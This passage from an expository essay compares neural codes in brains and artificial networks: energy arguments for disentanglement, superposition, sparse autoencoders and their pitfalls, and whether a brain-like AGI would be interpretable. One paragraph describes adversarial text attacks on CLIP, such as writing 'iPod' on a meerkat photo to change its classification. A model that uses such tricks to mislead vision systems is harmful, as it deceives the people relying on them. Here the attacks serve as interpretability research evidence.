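The rest of the brain receives the same output in both cases. Watching the animals learn may not reveal the difference between their codes either. Under the simplest error-correcting rule, each readout weight changes in proportion to the error times the neuron's firing rate. If both monkeys learn this way, the weight changes in one are a rotated copy of those in the other, and their behaviour matches throughout training.

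A rotation preserves the distances and angles between the population's responses, so a linear decoder works equally well on both monkeys and cross-condition generalisation is the same. The rotation only makes individual neurons harder to read. An experimenter could still tell the monkeys apart by stimulation, because adding 0.2 to neuron 1's response makes the first monkey overstate brightness by 0.2, while the second overstates both brightness and size by 0.14.

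### What a mixed code costs

Neuron 2 in the second monkey would have to fire at a negative rate whenever the spot's brightness exceeded its size, which is impossible. Adding a constant baseline of 0.71 keeps the rate from falling below zero, and the levers can subtract the baseline again. The mixed code therefore still works when firing rates can't be negative, but it requires more firing.

Theorists often measure energy use as mean squared activity. If brightness and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a mean square of 1/3, so the total for the first monkey's two neurons is 0.67. Each of the second monkey's neurons has a mean square of 7/12, for a total of 1.17. The mixed code therefore uses 75% more energy to carry the same information.

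The baseline accounts for all of the difference. A mean square is the variance plus the square of the average, and the variances add up to 0.17 in both monkeys. The squared averages add up to 0.5 in the first monkey and 1 in the second. Small rotations cost something too. For an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the total is

2/3 + ½ sin 2θ

so turning the code by only 10 degrees adds about a quarter. At 90 degrees the neurons have simply swapped variables, and the cost is back to 0.67. An animal that saves energy should therefore end up with the code that an observer can read.

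Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They considered independent variables with the same symmetric range, and neurons whose rates are weighted sums of those variables plus a baseline. They fixed the population's total variance, because otherwise a silent population would use the least energy. In the non-negative codes of this kind that use the least energy, each neuron encodes at most one variable.

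Their second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the variables and has to reproduce those mixtures. The published version was wrong as stated, and the researchers later added the missing assumptions, including that the firing rates are linear in the variables. Simulations support the general idea. In small networks trained on mixtures of six hidden variables, units specialised only when the researchers required activity to be non-negative and penalised both activity and connection weights.

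The theorems limit how many variables a neuron can encode, but they allow any number of neurons to encode the same variable. Because energy use scales with the square of the firing rate, four copies of a neuron, each firing at half the rate, use as much energy as the original (4 × (½)² = 1). Thousands of redundant grandmother cells would therefore use no more energy than one.

### Combinations that never occur

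The argument needs a weaker condition than independence. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether neurons should mix two variables depends mainly on which combinations of values occur at all. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline because both variables are extreme at some spot. If no such spot exists, a lower baseline is enough, and mixing may take less energy than using separate neurons.

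We can cut the corners off the square of possible spots, leaving a diamond whose points touch the middle of each side. Or we can keep only the corners, so that each variable is always 0 or 1, and let the two variables agree 90% of the time. The table gives the mean squared activity in each case.

| Spots that occur | Correlation | One variable per neuron | 45-degree mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
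| Diamond, no corners | 0 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Corners only, 90% agreement | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Mixing saves energy for the diamond, even though brightness and size are uncorrelated there, but uses more energy for the corners, despite the strong correlation between the two.

Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition for when linear networks with more neurons than variables form a pure code, and found that removing a single data point can turn a pure code into a mixed one. The pattern also appeared in nonlinear networks. One was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Its units became mixed when the researchers removed the corner combinations of region and position from the training data, but not when they removed the combinations along the diagonal.

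This theory might explain why two experiments published in 2019 found different effects of reward on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. Butler and colleagues reported that rewards rotated the cells' maps but left them purely spatial. Boccara and colleagues reported that the maps warped towards the rewards, which mixed location with reward. Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, so some combinations of the animal's position and its distance from a reward never occurred. Butler's group alternated fixed sites with periods of random rewards, which allowed every combination. When Dorrell and colleagues simulated the two designs, the units kept location and reward separate until every simulated room had fixed rewards. This is a good explanation, but the researchers proposed it after both experiments. A direct test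 would be to add some sessions with random rewards to Boccara's design and see whether the warping disappears.

Under the exact condition, a combination that occurs once in a million trials could determine the whole code, because the condition assumes that the network must reproduce every case perfectly. If the network can make small errors, very rare combinations don't affect its code, so in practice "never occurs" means something like "hardly ever occurs".

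Dorrell and colleagues also show how an experimenter could mistake pure neurons for mixed ones. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the units encoding the third were mixed, because the third object's position can be partly predicted from the other two.

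In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) later addressed rotation more directly. For each pair of stimuli, they multiplied each neuron's two responses and added up the products across the population. Rotating the code leaves these sums unchanged. They found that if the neurons' tuning curves are different enough from each other, the best possible set of sums fits only one set of tuning curves, which partly justifies studying neurons one at a time.

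### Enough neurons and too few

Most of these proofs assume that neurons are linear in the variables. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, asked when a network's neurons would become linear in the variables by themselves. Their networks receive inputs that depend on hidden variables in a complicated but reversible way, and learn to predict labels whose probabilities depend on weighted sums of those variables. For example, if two labels depend on brightness alone and a third on brightness plus size, there are two independent sums. Zhou and Klindt proved four results about networks that predict the labels as well as possible.

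| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as many neurons as independent sums | The activity that the readout uses is a linear mixture of the variables |
| Fewer neurons than independent sums | The activity is generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
| Exactly as many neurons as variables and independent sums, non-negative variables and firing rates, least energy | Each neuron encodes one variable |
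| Enough neurons for a linear code, few variables active at once, and a mixture that keeps them distinguishable | Someone who knows how the variables were mixed can recover each of them |

The first result does not solve the rotation problem, because any linear mixture works. Surplus neurons can also carry activity that the readout ignores, and the task does not constrain that activity.

Two neurons and three variables can illustrate the last result. Variable A drives only neuron 1, B drives only neuron 2, and C drives both equally. If no more than one variable is ever active, the ratio of the two firing rates shows which one it is, and their size shows how active it is. A linear decoder can't do this. To detect C, it would have to give 0 when neither neuron fires and when only one fires, but any weighted sum that does so also gives 0 when both fire. If A and B can be active together, they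 can produce the same rates as C, and no decoder can then tell the two cases apart.

Recovering the variables can therefore require searching for the few active ones that best explain the neural activity, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues compare how many neurons this search and a linear decoder need. The number grows roughly in proportion to how many variables are active at once for a sparse search, if the neurons mix the variables suitably, but nearly with the square of how many are active for a linear decoder that must work for every combination of them.

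### Simulations, networks and two macaques

Zhou and Klindt first tested the theorems on simulated data, using eight independent sums and between two and ten neurons. Nonlinear networks beat linear ones with fewer than eight neurons, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

Researchers tested the one-variable-per-neuron result with five hidden variables, scoring each network by how well its units correlated with the variables, where 1 is a perfect match. The readable code appeared slowly, and only 3 of 10 networks reached 0.9 within a million training steps, although all 10 did when the researchers penalised large weights. A brain could therefore have mixed neurons because it has not finished optimising. Prefrontal neurons in the monkeys that learned a rule about colour and shape did start out randomly mixed and become more selective.

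With the weight penalty, the score was 0.99. It was still 0.97 when the hidden variables were moderately correlated, and also when the units could take negative values. But it fell to 0.05 when the hidden variables were as often negative as positive. In these simulations, keeping the variables non-negative mattered much more than keeping the units non-negative.

In a test of sparse recovery, eight neurons encoded 16 variables, of which one to three were active at a time. A sparse search recovered the variables almost perfectly, while a linear decoder explained only about half of their variation. A method that had to learn the mixture from the activity alone, as an observer of a brain would, scored about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly worse with more. The theorem guarantees that the information is present in the activity, but not that an observer will find it.

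Nobody knows the true hidden variables of a real network or brain, so tests on these systems had to be indirect. If a unit has captured a real variable, another system that learned from similar data should contain a similar unit. Zhou and Klindt automatically scored each unit's interpretability and measured its highest correlation with any unit in a second system. In all twelve comparisons among four vision networks, more interpretable units had closer matches. Three language models showed the same pattern more weakly.

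The brain data were recordings from the temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and matching was 0.16 for one animal's 110 neurons and 0.14 for the other's 58. Neither was statistically significant, so the paper's abstract goes too far in listing macaque cortex among the systems that validate the theory. Even a strong correlation could be due to noise, which makes a neuron's responses harder to interpret and also lowers its correlation with every other neuron. The alignment that Higgins and colleagues found between face cells and the units of a β-VAE is better evidence that neurons in this region favour particular axes.

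### Which assumptions a brain meets

No brain region is likely to have exactly as many neurons as variables. The medial temporal lobe has far more neurons than a person has concepts, so Zhou and Klindt's third result doesn't apply to it. The results of Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues can still apply because they allow spare neurons and duplicates.

A region that has to represent every combination of the variables in a task may have too few neurons, and the benefits of overlapping codes can then outweigh their drawbacks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that overlap can help a network that stores many sparse features in *d* units. The amount the network can recover grows in proportion to *d* if the features don't overlap, but with *d*³ if they overlap, are very sparse, and are read by a decoder that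 cubes its inputs. Overlap brings no such gain with a linear decoder.

The theories also assume a fixed task with known outputs. Whittington and colleagues note that only the concepts that a later stage reads out need their own neurons. A trained network's outputs are the labels it has to predict, but for a hippocampus, researchers would have to know what the rest of the brain reads out from it, which probably changes from hour to hour.

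The energy argument is weak for the concepts that concept cells represent, even though Whittington and colleagues and Zhou and Klindt both offer explanations of grandmother cells. In Zhou and Klindt's proof, the extra energy used when one neuron encodes two variables is proportional to the average product of the two. That product is large for brightness and size, since every spot has both, but almost zero for two people who rarely come to mind at the same moment. Suppose each concept is active in one moment out of 10,000, independently of the others. A neuron that responds to a hundred concepts would then use only about 1% more energy than a hundred neurons with one concept each. Separate neurons would also make the concepts a little easier to read out, but two concepts that share 0.5% of their cells are already easy to tell apart.

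Saving energy therefore barely favours cells that respond to one concept over cells that respond to the hundred or so that Waydo and colleagues estimated. The energy calculation also predicts that related concepts should be the least likely to share a cell, because the average product is larger for concepts that often come up together, but De Falco and colleagues found the opposite. Shared cells may help one memory call up another, a benefit the energy calculation leaves out.

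The prefrontal cortex is harder for these theories to explain. They allow for mixed neurons there if the task requires a combination that no weighted sum of the variables can provide, such as a response to red circles and green squares only. But Bernardi and colleagues gave their monkeys a task that included all eight combinations of context, action and reward. If later stages only had to read out those three variables, then by both the independence and the range criterion each variable should have had its own neurons, but such neurons were rare. Whittington and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of separate neural representations, but the variables were separated along different directions of the population's activity, not into different neurons.

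One reasonable explanation is that the monkeys also had to combine the context with a picture to choose an action. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that such demands may explain some of the mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex. Whittington and colleagues propose that highly trained animals might instead sort each trial into one of a few familiar types. But their theory assigns each category its own neurons, so this sorting should produce cells that respond to particular types of trial. Many recorded cells instead respond to several types to different degrees.

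The mouse survey by Posani and colleagues is also hard to explain this way. In the deep networks that Whittington and colleagues trained on nonlinear data, units in the early layers mixed variables, while units in the later layers each coded for one. In the mouse cortex, clustering weakened from sensory to higher areas. This trend is the opposite of the one in the networks, although the comparison is loose because the cortex is not a simple chain of layers that ends in a single output.

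The theories can therefore accommodate a difference between the temporal lobe and the prefrontal cortex, but they don't predict it. Researchers first have to decide which variables each region's outputs need and whether a weighted sum can supply them, and so far they have mostly done this after seeing the neurons. If they can explain every mixed neuron by a nonlinear demand that nobody measured, and every pure one by the lack of such a demand, no recording could count against the theories. To test them, researchers would have to train animals on two versions of a task with the same stimuli and responses, one that a weighted sum can solve and one that it can't, and predict beforehand which animals will have the readable neurons.

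## Artificial networks whose every unit can be recorded

The theories in the last section are hard to test on brains, because nobody knows which variables a region has to represent and electrodes reach only a tiny share of its neurons. Artificial networks remove the second obstacle, because researchers can record every unit, the counterpart of a neuron, on any number of inputs. They can also repeat a trial exactly and set any unit to any value. If a network is still hard to read under these conditions, better electrodes alone will not make a brain readable.

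### Spider-Man in a vision network

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units resembling concept cells in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". The team found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the sitcom *Friends* responded to her.

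These units also responded to many things their labels don't cover. The Spider-Man unit responded to real spiders and to other characters from the films, a "yellow" unit to the written words "banana" and "lemon", and a Hitler unit to German food. A Donald Trump unit responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. The team collected about 650 images that activated this unit to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. His name is therefore a good label for the unit's strongest responses but a poorer one for the rest, much as with neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The unit's activity also went clearly negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King, whereas the activity of a concept cell that is almost silent at baseline can't fall much further.

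Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 units from one layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, with several recognisable meanings, and could not interpret the other 6%. Studies of concept cells have no comparable figure because they usually report on neurons that have already responded to something. But Goh and colleagues judged each unit by the pictures and words that activated it most, which again favours strong responses.

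CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. The Trump unit, for example, helps to represent Pence. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but its researchers found neither a San Francisco unit nor a neat combination of units such as "California" and "city". Failing to find a San Francisco cell in a patient would mean almost nothing, since the electrodes miss nearly every cell. But the researchers could examine every unit in CLIP, so their failure is reasonable evidence that some pattern across the units represents the concept.

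In *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht objects to comparing these units with the Halle Berry cell because CLIP's training rewards linking pictures to words. That explains why the network as a whole connects a face with a name, but not why a single unit does, which Feucht also finds surprising.

Some units in language models are easy to label too. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who fitted decoders limited to a few units at a time. Using decoders limited to one unit, they found, for example, a unit that was active for Python code. In early layers, however, many units responded to several unrelated word sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a test for one concept can miss finer ones. A small model might have one unit for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate units for acronyms, programming constants and shouting.

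### Three features in two units

One explanation for units with several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with small networks that had to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Shi and colleagues describe one of the arrangements these networks learned, which fits three features into two units.

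The three features can be called "dog", "piano" and "rain". On a graph of the two units' activity, each feature pushes the activity in its own direction, and the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for piano and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A feature can be read back by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

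| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog, read back | Piano, read back | Rain, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and piano | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only dog is active, the totals for piano and rain are both −0.5 because the directions overlap. Replacing negative totals with zero removes this interference, but the method fails when features are active together. Dog and piano together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together give the same totals as no active features, so no decoder could recover them.

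Such coincidences are rare if the features are rare. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once about three times in 10,000. If each is active half the time, two or more are active at once half the time. The network would then do better to drop one feature and give each of the others its own unit.

A network's design also affects how many features its units represent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) describes a network with six hidden units that was trained on 20 features, each active a tenth of the time, and learned to represent about ten of them. Another network had its six units divided into three groups of two, with each input using only one group. It represented about eight features, and features in different groups could not interfere with each other. In larger versions,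 superposition fell as the number of groups rose, but the undivided network rebuilt its inputs somewhat more accurately.

### Three terms that are easy to confuse

Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition overlap in meaning, but they describe different things. Mixed selectivity concerns how one neuron's response depends on the variables of a task. Polysemanticity concerns whether the things one unit responds to are related, which is partly a human judgement. Superposition concerns whether the directions of features overlap across a whole population.

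| Code | Mixed selectivity? | Polysemantic? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and size, rotated by 45 degrees across two neurons | Yes, linear | Yes | No |
| A neuron that fires only for red circles | Yes, nonlinear | Not if "red circle" counts as one thing | No |
| Dog, piano and rain in two units | Yes, linear | Yes | Yes |

In the rotated code, the two features still lie at right angles, so rotating the axes back gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can give three features their own axes in two units. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires overlapping directions. Two directions can overlap only if at least one unit contributes to both, so superposition always produces units that respond to more than one feature. Such units can also occur without superposition, as they do in the rotated code.

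*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that we should expect polysemantic units even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The terminology is also confusing, because Chaudhari and colleagues call a network "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition, even if its individual units remain mixed.

Yan and Hayden compare hippocampal neurons to superposition, but neurons that respond to unrelated words could instead belong to a rotated code. To show superposition, researchers would need evidence that the directions for different meanings overlap.

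### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the dog example we know the three directions, but in a trained network nobody does. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them from the activity alone. The idea came from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that sparse coding could explain what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Applied to an artificial network, it works like this:

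1. Run the network on a large number of texts or pictures and save the activity of one layer each time.
2. Set up a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has units. Each entry has a direction, which starts out random.
3. For each saved pattern, an encoder computes how active each entry should be, usually as a weighted sum of the units' activity with negative results set to zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activity and adds the results to rebuild the pattern.
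5. Adjust the encoder and the directions to make this cost as small as possible:

   cost = squared error of the rebuilt pattern + λ × sum of the entries' activities

6. Look at the inputs that activate each entry most, and give the entry a label.

The number λ sets how strongly training penalises activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that researchers often keep every direction at the same length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activities.

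The penalty makes the method find the right directions in the example. A dictionary with an entry for each of the three features can rebuild the piano pattern, (−0.5, 0.87), with a single entry at 1. A dictionary whose entries point along the two units' axes needs 0.5 from one entry and 0.87 from another, a total of 1.37. Both dictionaries rebuild the pattern perfectly, but the first has a smaller penalty. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested the method on invented activity with known features and found that it could recover them.

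The penalty also makes the recovered activity too low. When only dog is active, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *z* is the activity of dog's entry. The loss is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, the entry's activity is 10% too low. A variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* most active entries.

### What can go wrong

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs a network's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, an analyst studying a network that had been shown only red circles would have no reason to distinguish red from round.

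Sparsity can also create dictionary entries for combinations that the network does not represent as units. For example, a network might have one neuron for red and one for circles, each at 1 when its feature is present. Representing a red circle with separate entries for red and circle requires a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red circle" entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same pattern with an activity of 1.41. Given enough spare entries, training will therefore favour one for red circles, and an analyst who trusted the dictionary would report grandmother cells for red circles in a population that has only pure neurons.

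The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "scientist" entry that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. They compare this with examining something at a finer resolution, which is fair if the network itself distinguishes these people in the same way. But the analyst chooses the size of the dictionary, so the method does not show whether the network's own unit of meaning is "scientist" or "Einstein".

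The results of control experiments are more worrying. Researchers often score an entry by writing a description of it, usually with a language model, and testing how well the description predicts when the entry is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* finds that such scores are not reliably better for a trained language model than for one with random weights. One likely reason is that different words produce different activity even in a random network, so a dictionary can find easily described entries for them. In 2026, Shi and colleagues similarly found that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. A good description can therefore reflect the structure of the texts more than anything the network has learned.

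A simpler method than a sparse autoencoder may find directions that are easier to interpret. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that directions from *k*-means, the clustering algorithm that Posani and colleagues used on mouse neurons, were easier to interpret than those from a sparse autoencoder, which were easier to interpret than individual units.

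Two dictionaries trained on the same activity from different random starts should match if they describe the network, but they match only in part, and how closely depends on their design. Since the network is the same in both runs, any mismatch must come from the method. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders of the kind described above are more consistent than some TopK variants. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes consistency an explicit goal and pursues it with other forms of sparse coding. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead applies a statistical method that limits the share of false discoveries by requiring each feature to outperform an artificial stand-in.

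Disagreement between separately trained networks is harder to interpret, because the networks may really differ. Goh and colleagues found that chance partly determines which people CLIP has a unit for. Trump was the only person with a unit in every version they examined.

Dictionaries also leave some activity unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. Even a small unexplained share can contain many features. Suppose 20 equally strong features are active at any moment, and one of them always comes from a set of 10,000 rare features. A dictionary that missed all 10,000 would still explain about 95% of the activity. If concepts in the brain are active as rarely as the ones concept cells represent, a dictionary of brain activity could reach the same average score and still miss most of what a person knows.

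### Changing a feature directly

Because descriptions are weak evidence, researchers also intervene on networks, much as they stimulate or silence cortex. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which switching off one unit that responded to snow lowered a scene-classifying network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. In a second network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the area covered by trees. Activating "door" units added doors to buildings, but not to the sky.

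These experiments avoid several problems with electrodes, since no current spreads to neighbouring units or excites passing fibres. But as the doors show, the effect still depends on what else the network is processing. Similarly, the monkeys in Shahbazi and colleagues' experiment found stimulation hardest to detect when looking at a blank screen. The label "door" is correct, but an observer cannot predict from it when the unit will produce a door.

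Superposition can also cause a change to one feature to alter another. Suppose dog is active, so the two units are at (1, 0), and an experimenter adds the piano direction, (−0.5, 0.87). The units move to (0.5, 0.87), which reads back as dog and piano each at half strength, so adding piano has halved the reading for dog. An unexpected change in behaviour could therefore come from this interference even if the piano direction is labelled correctly.

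Goh and colleagues predicted that writing on a picture would mislead CLIP, because many of its units respond to written words as well as objects. When they put the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI describes a similar trick with a finance unit, which responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit. Such predictions are stronger evidence for a unit's label than a description is, because they concern behaviour that nobody used to choose the label.

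Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by how much evidence they need. Their scale includes decoding, unlabelled discovery and intervention, in that order, much like the senses of "readable" used for brains, but it adds two steps. The first, just before intervention, is to replace the whole layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and check whether the network still behaves the same, which can't be done in a brain. The second, required for the strongest claim, is an account of the features that predicts what the network will do in new situations.

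### Dictionaries for recorded neurons

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to brains, where they face two difficulties that artificial networks avoid. First, recordings miss most of the neurons. If an electrode picked up only unit 1 in the dog example, piano and rain would both produce −0.5, and no algorithm could tell them apart. Second, there is little data. The film that Gerken and colleagues used contains only about 3,100 separate windows of 1.6 seconds, not many more than the 2,286 neurons they recorded. A dictionary with more entries than neurons would have almost one entry for each window, so each entry could represent a single window instead of a feature that recurs.

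Whole-brain recordings come closest to solving the first problem. *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics* describes a sparse model of activity across the brains of zebrafish larvae. The model grouped neurons into assemblies without any information about their location, yet the typical assembly connected to only three anatomical regions. Principal component analysis, which does not favour sparse solutions, produced unspecific assemblies that were hard to relate to anatomy. Because the sparse model didn't use location, its match with anatomy supports the way it grouped the neurons, but doesn't show what an assembly represents.

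With smaller recordings, researchers often build knowledge of the experiment into the analysis. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes DUNL, a method that models a neuron's activity as a sum of short responses to events, each with a time and a strength. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into a part for salience, or how much an event stands out, and a part for value. Total firing alone does not distinguish the two. DUNL does not always work without labels. In *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, researchers supplied the time of each odour pulse, and DUNL learned only the shape and strength of each neuron's response.

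In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (2025), Costa, Matias and colleagues studied dopamine signals in a mouse that was behaving more freely, so there was no fixed list of events to supply. They measured light from many nerve fibres at once, so a feature in these data corresponds to a small area of the brain rather than a single cell.

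*Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) explains a method that Zimnik, An and colleagues published in *Neuron* the same year. The method assumes that separate computations happen at different moments, so it looks for patterns across a population that are each active only part of the time. For instance, if preparing a movement and carrying it out use different directions of activity, the method can separate them even when every neuron takes part in both. Like a sparse autoencoder, it will have trouble separating two computations that always happen together.

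*A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* introduces NLDisco, software that applies sparse dictionaries to several kinds of neural recording. NLDisco recovered the known features of an artificial dataset. This test is necessary but easier than one on a brain, because the researchers chose the features when they built the data.

Other researchers have studied a model of the brain's activity instead of the activity itself. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained to model neurons in the visual cortex. Such a model can generate as much activity as an analyst wants, which solves the shortage of data. But the entries in the autoencoder's dictionary describe the model, and another model that predicted the neurons equally well might yield different entries.

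Lepori and two co-authors (2026) reversed the procedure by using features that sparse autoencoders had found in a language model to predict brain scans of eight people. The features are labeled, so a good prediction suggests what a patch of cortex responds to. But every doubt about the features also applies to this inference, and scans can't show what single neurons respond to.

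## Would a learner with human concepts be readable?

Suppose engineers built an artificial system that learned the way the cortex and hippocampus do and used human concepts in its behaviour. It would tell dogs from wolves, recognise Jennifer Aniston with a new haircut, and know what a grudge is. Nobody has built such a system. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that nobody knows how it works. But recordings from brains and artificial networks give some idea of what an observer would find inside such a system.

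### A world-model without labels

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides innate drives such as hunger.

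In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch. If so, the learner's model of the world would be a huge unlabeled structure, and even an engineer who wrote the learning algorithm would have no list of what it had learned. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the likely supporters of this view and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among its opponents. If the opponents are right, an observer might know roughly where to look for some things. But most of the structure would still need labels, because evolution can't have built in concepts like that of Jennifer Aniston.

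Byrnes accepts that people might manage to understand any one entry in this world-model, given enough time. He gives four reasons not to rely on it:

- Some entries may defy description, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming.
- There would be millions of entries. At an hour each, a million would take one person about 500 working years.
- The system would keep learning, so somebody would have to keep pausing it to check what had changed.
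- A company that kept pausing its system might lose out to one that didn't.

The last reason, competition, would apply even to a system that was easy to read. Software could help label the large number of entries, but automatic descriptions of features can score about as well on a random network as on a trained one, so labels produced quickly aren't necessarily good. Brain recordings most directly support the point about continued learning, since Ison and colleagues saw cells begin responding to a second picture within a single session.

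Byrnes also calls it a red herring to ask whether a brain-like system would be easier to read than a language model, because these problems would arise with both. But the question still seems to matter, because the first three problems come in degrees. An observer who needs a minute per entry is much better off than one who needs a day.

### Would different learners find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, is more optimistic. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as Jenner, Lang and Chan summarise it in *Natural Abstractions*, is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If so, an observer could start with a list of human concepts and expect to find most of them in the learner.

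In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions but explain the world with different hidden variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variable must be expressible in terms of the other's.

A bag contains either only red marbles or only blue ones, and somebody draws two. Bob describes the bag by its colour. He can learn the colour from either marble alone, and once he knows it, he learns nothing more about one marble by seeing the other. Alice describes the bag differently, but once she knows her description of it, she also learns nothing about one marble by seeing the other. Her description must therefore determine the colour, because otherwise the first marble would reveal the colour and she would learn something about the second. So Bob's description can be worked out from Alice's, even if hers includes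 other information.

Many everyday concepts roughly fit these conditions. For example, a bark, a wagging tail or a photograph alone can reveal a dog. It is less clear whether a grudge or the salesperson's charm fits them. The proof also requires the agents to agree in all their predictions, but an observer can only check that the learner behaves as people do in the situations tested.

Under the heading *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, the critics raised the problem that matters most to an observer, which is how a learner stores its abstractions. Alice's description settles the colour, but she might store it in one neuron or spread it over a million, and her behaviour would be the same either way, as with the rotated codes. The critics also doubted that Wentworth's programme was much closer to major empirical tests than it had been two years earlier. Wentworth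 replied that he had many bits of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all in a form others could check.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still treats reliable interpretability as a goal not yet reached. He wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to achieve it, then search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and redirect the system towards it. His disagreement with Byrnes is therefore smaller than it first appears, since similar concepts could exist in every learner and still be hard to find among millions of unlabelled entries.

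### What full access adds

In an artificial learner, as in CLIP, an observer could record every unit, repeat a run exactly, change one unit at a time and trace every connection. How much this helps depends on which sense of "readable" we mean.

An observer can read a single unit only if the unit has few meanings or the observer knows all of them. Full access helps most with learning all the meanings. Listing everything that a few dozen of a patient's cells respond to would take about 100 hours of pictures. A machine that processed 100 pictures per second would get through 20,000 concepts in 200 seconds, and the observer would have the list for every unit. The observer could then usually identify a concept from a few active units, so a code like the one in the hippocampus could be far more readable in a machine than in a patient. The lists would help less with units that have an intermediate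 response to most conditions, as many cells in the prefrontal cortex do.

Decoding a variable requires labelled examples of it and a decoder that still works outside the cases used to fit it. Methods for fitting such decoders already exist. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear probes, the decoders researchers fit to the layers of artificial networks, are essentially the same as a standard method for analysing brain scans. With unlimited trials, the observer could test the decoder across many more conditions than an experimenter can with a monkey.

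Finding the learner's variables without labels is harder, because they have to leave a pattern in its activity that an algorithm can find, and someone then has to recognise what the pattern means. A sparse autoencoder, for example, needs concepts that are rarely active and don't always occur together.

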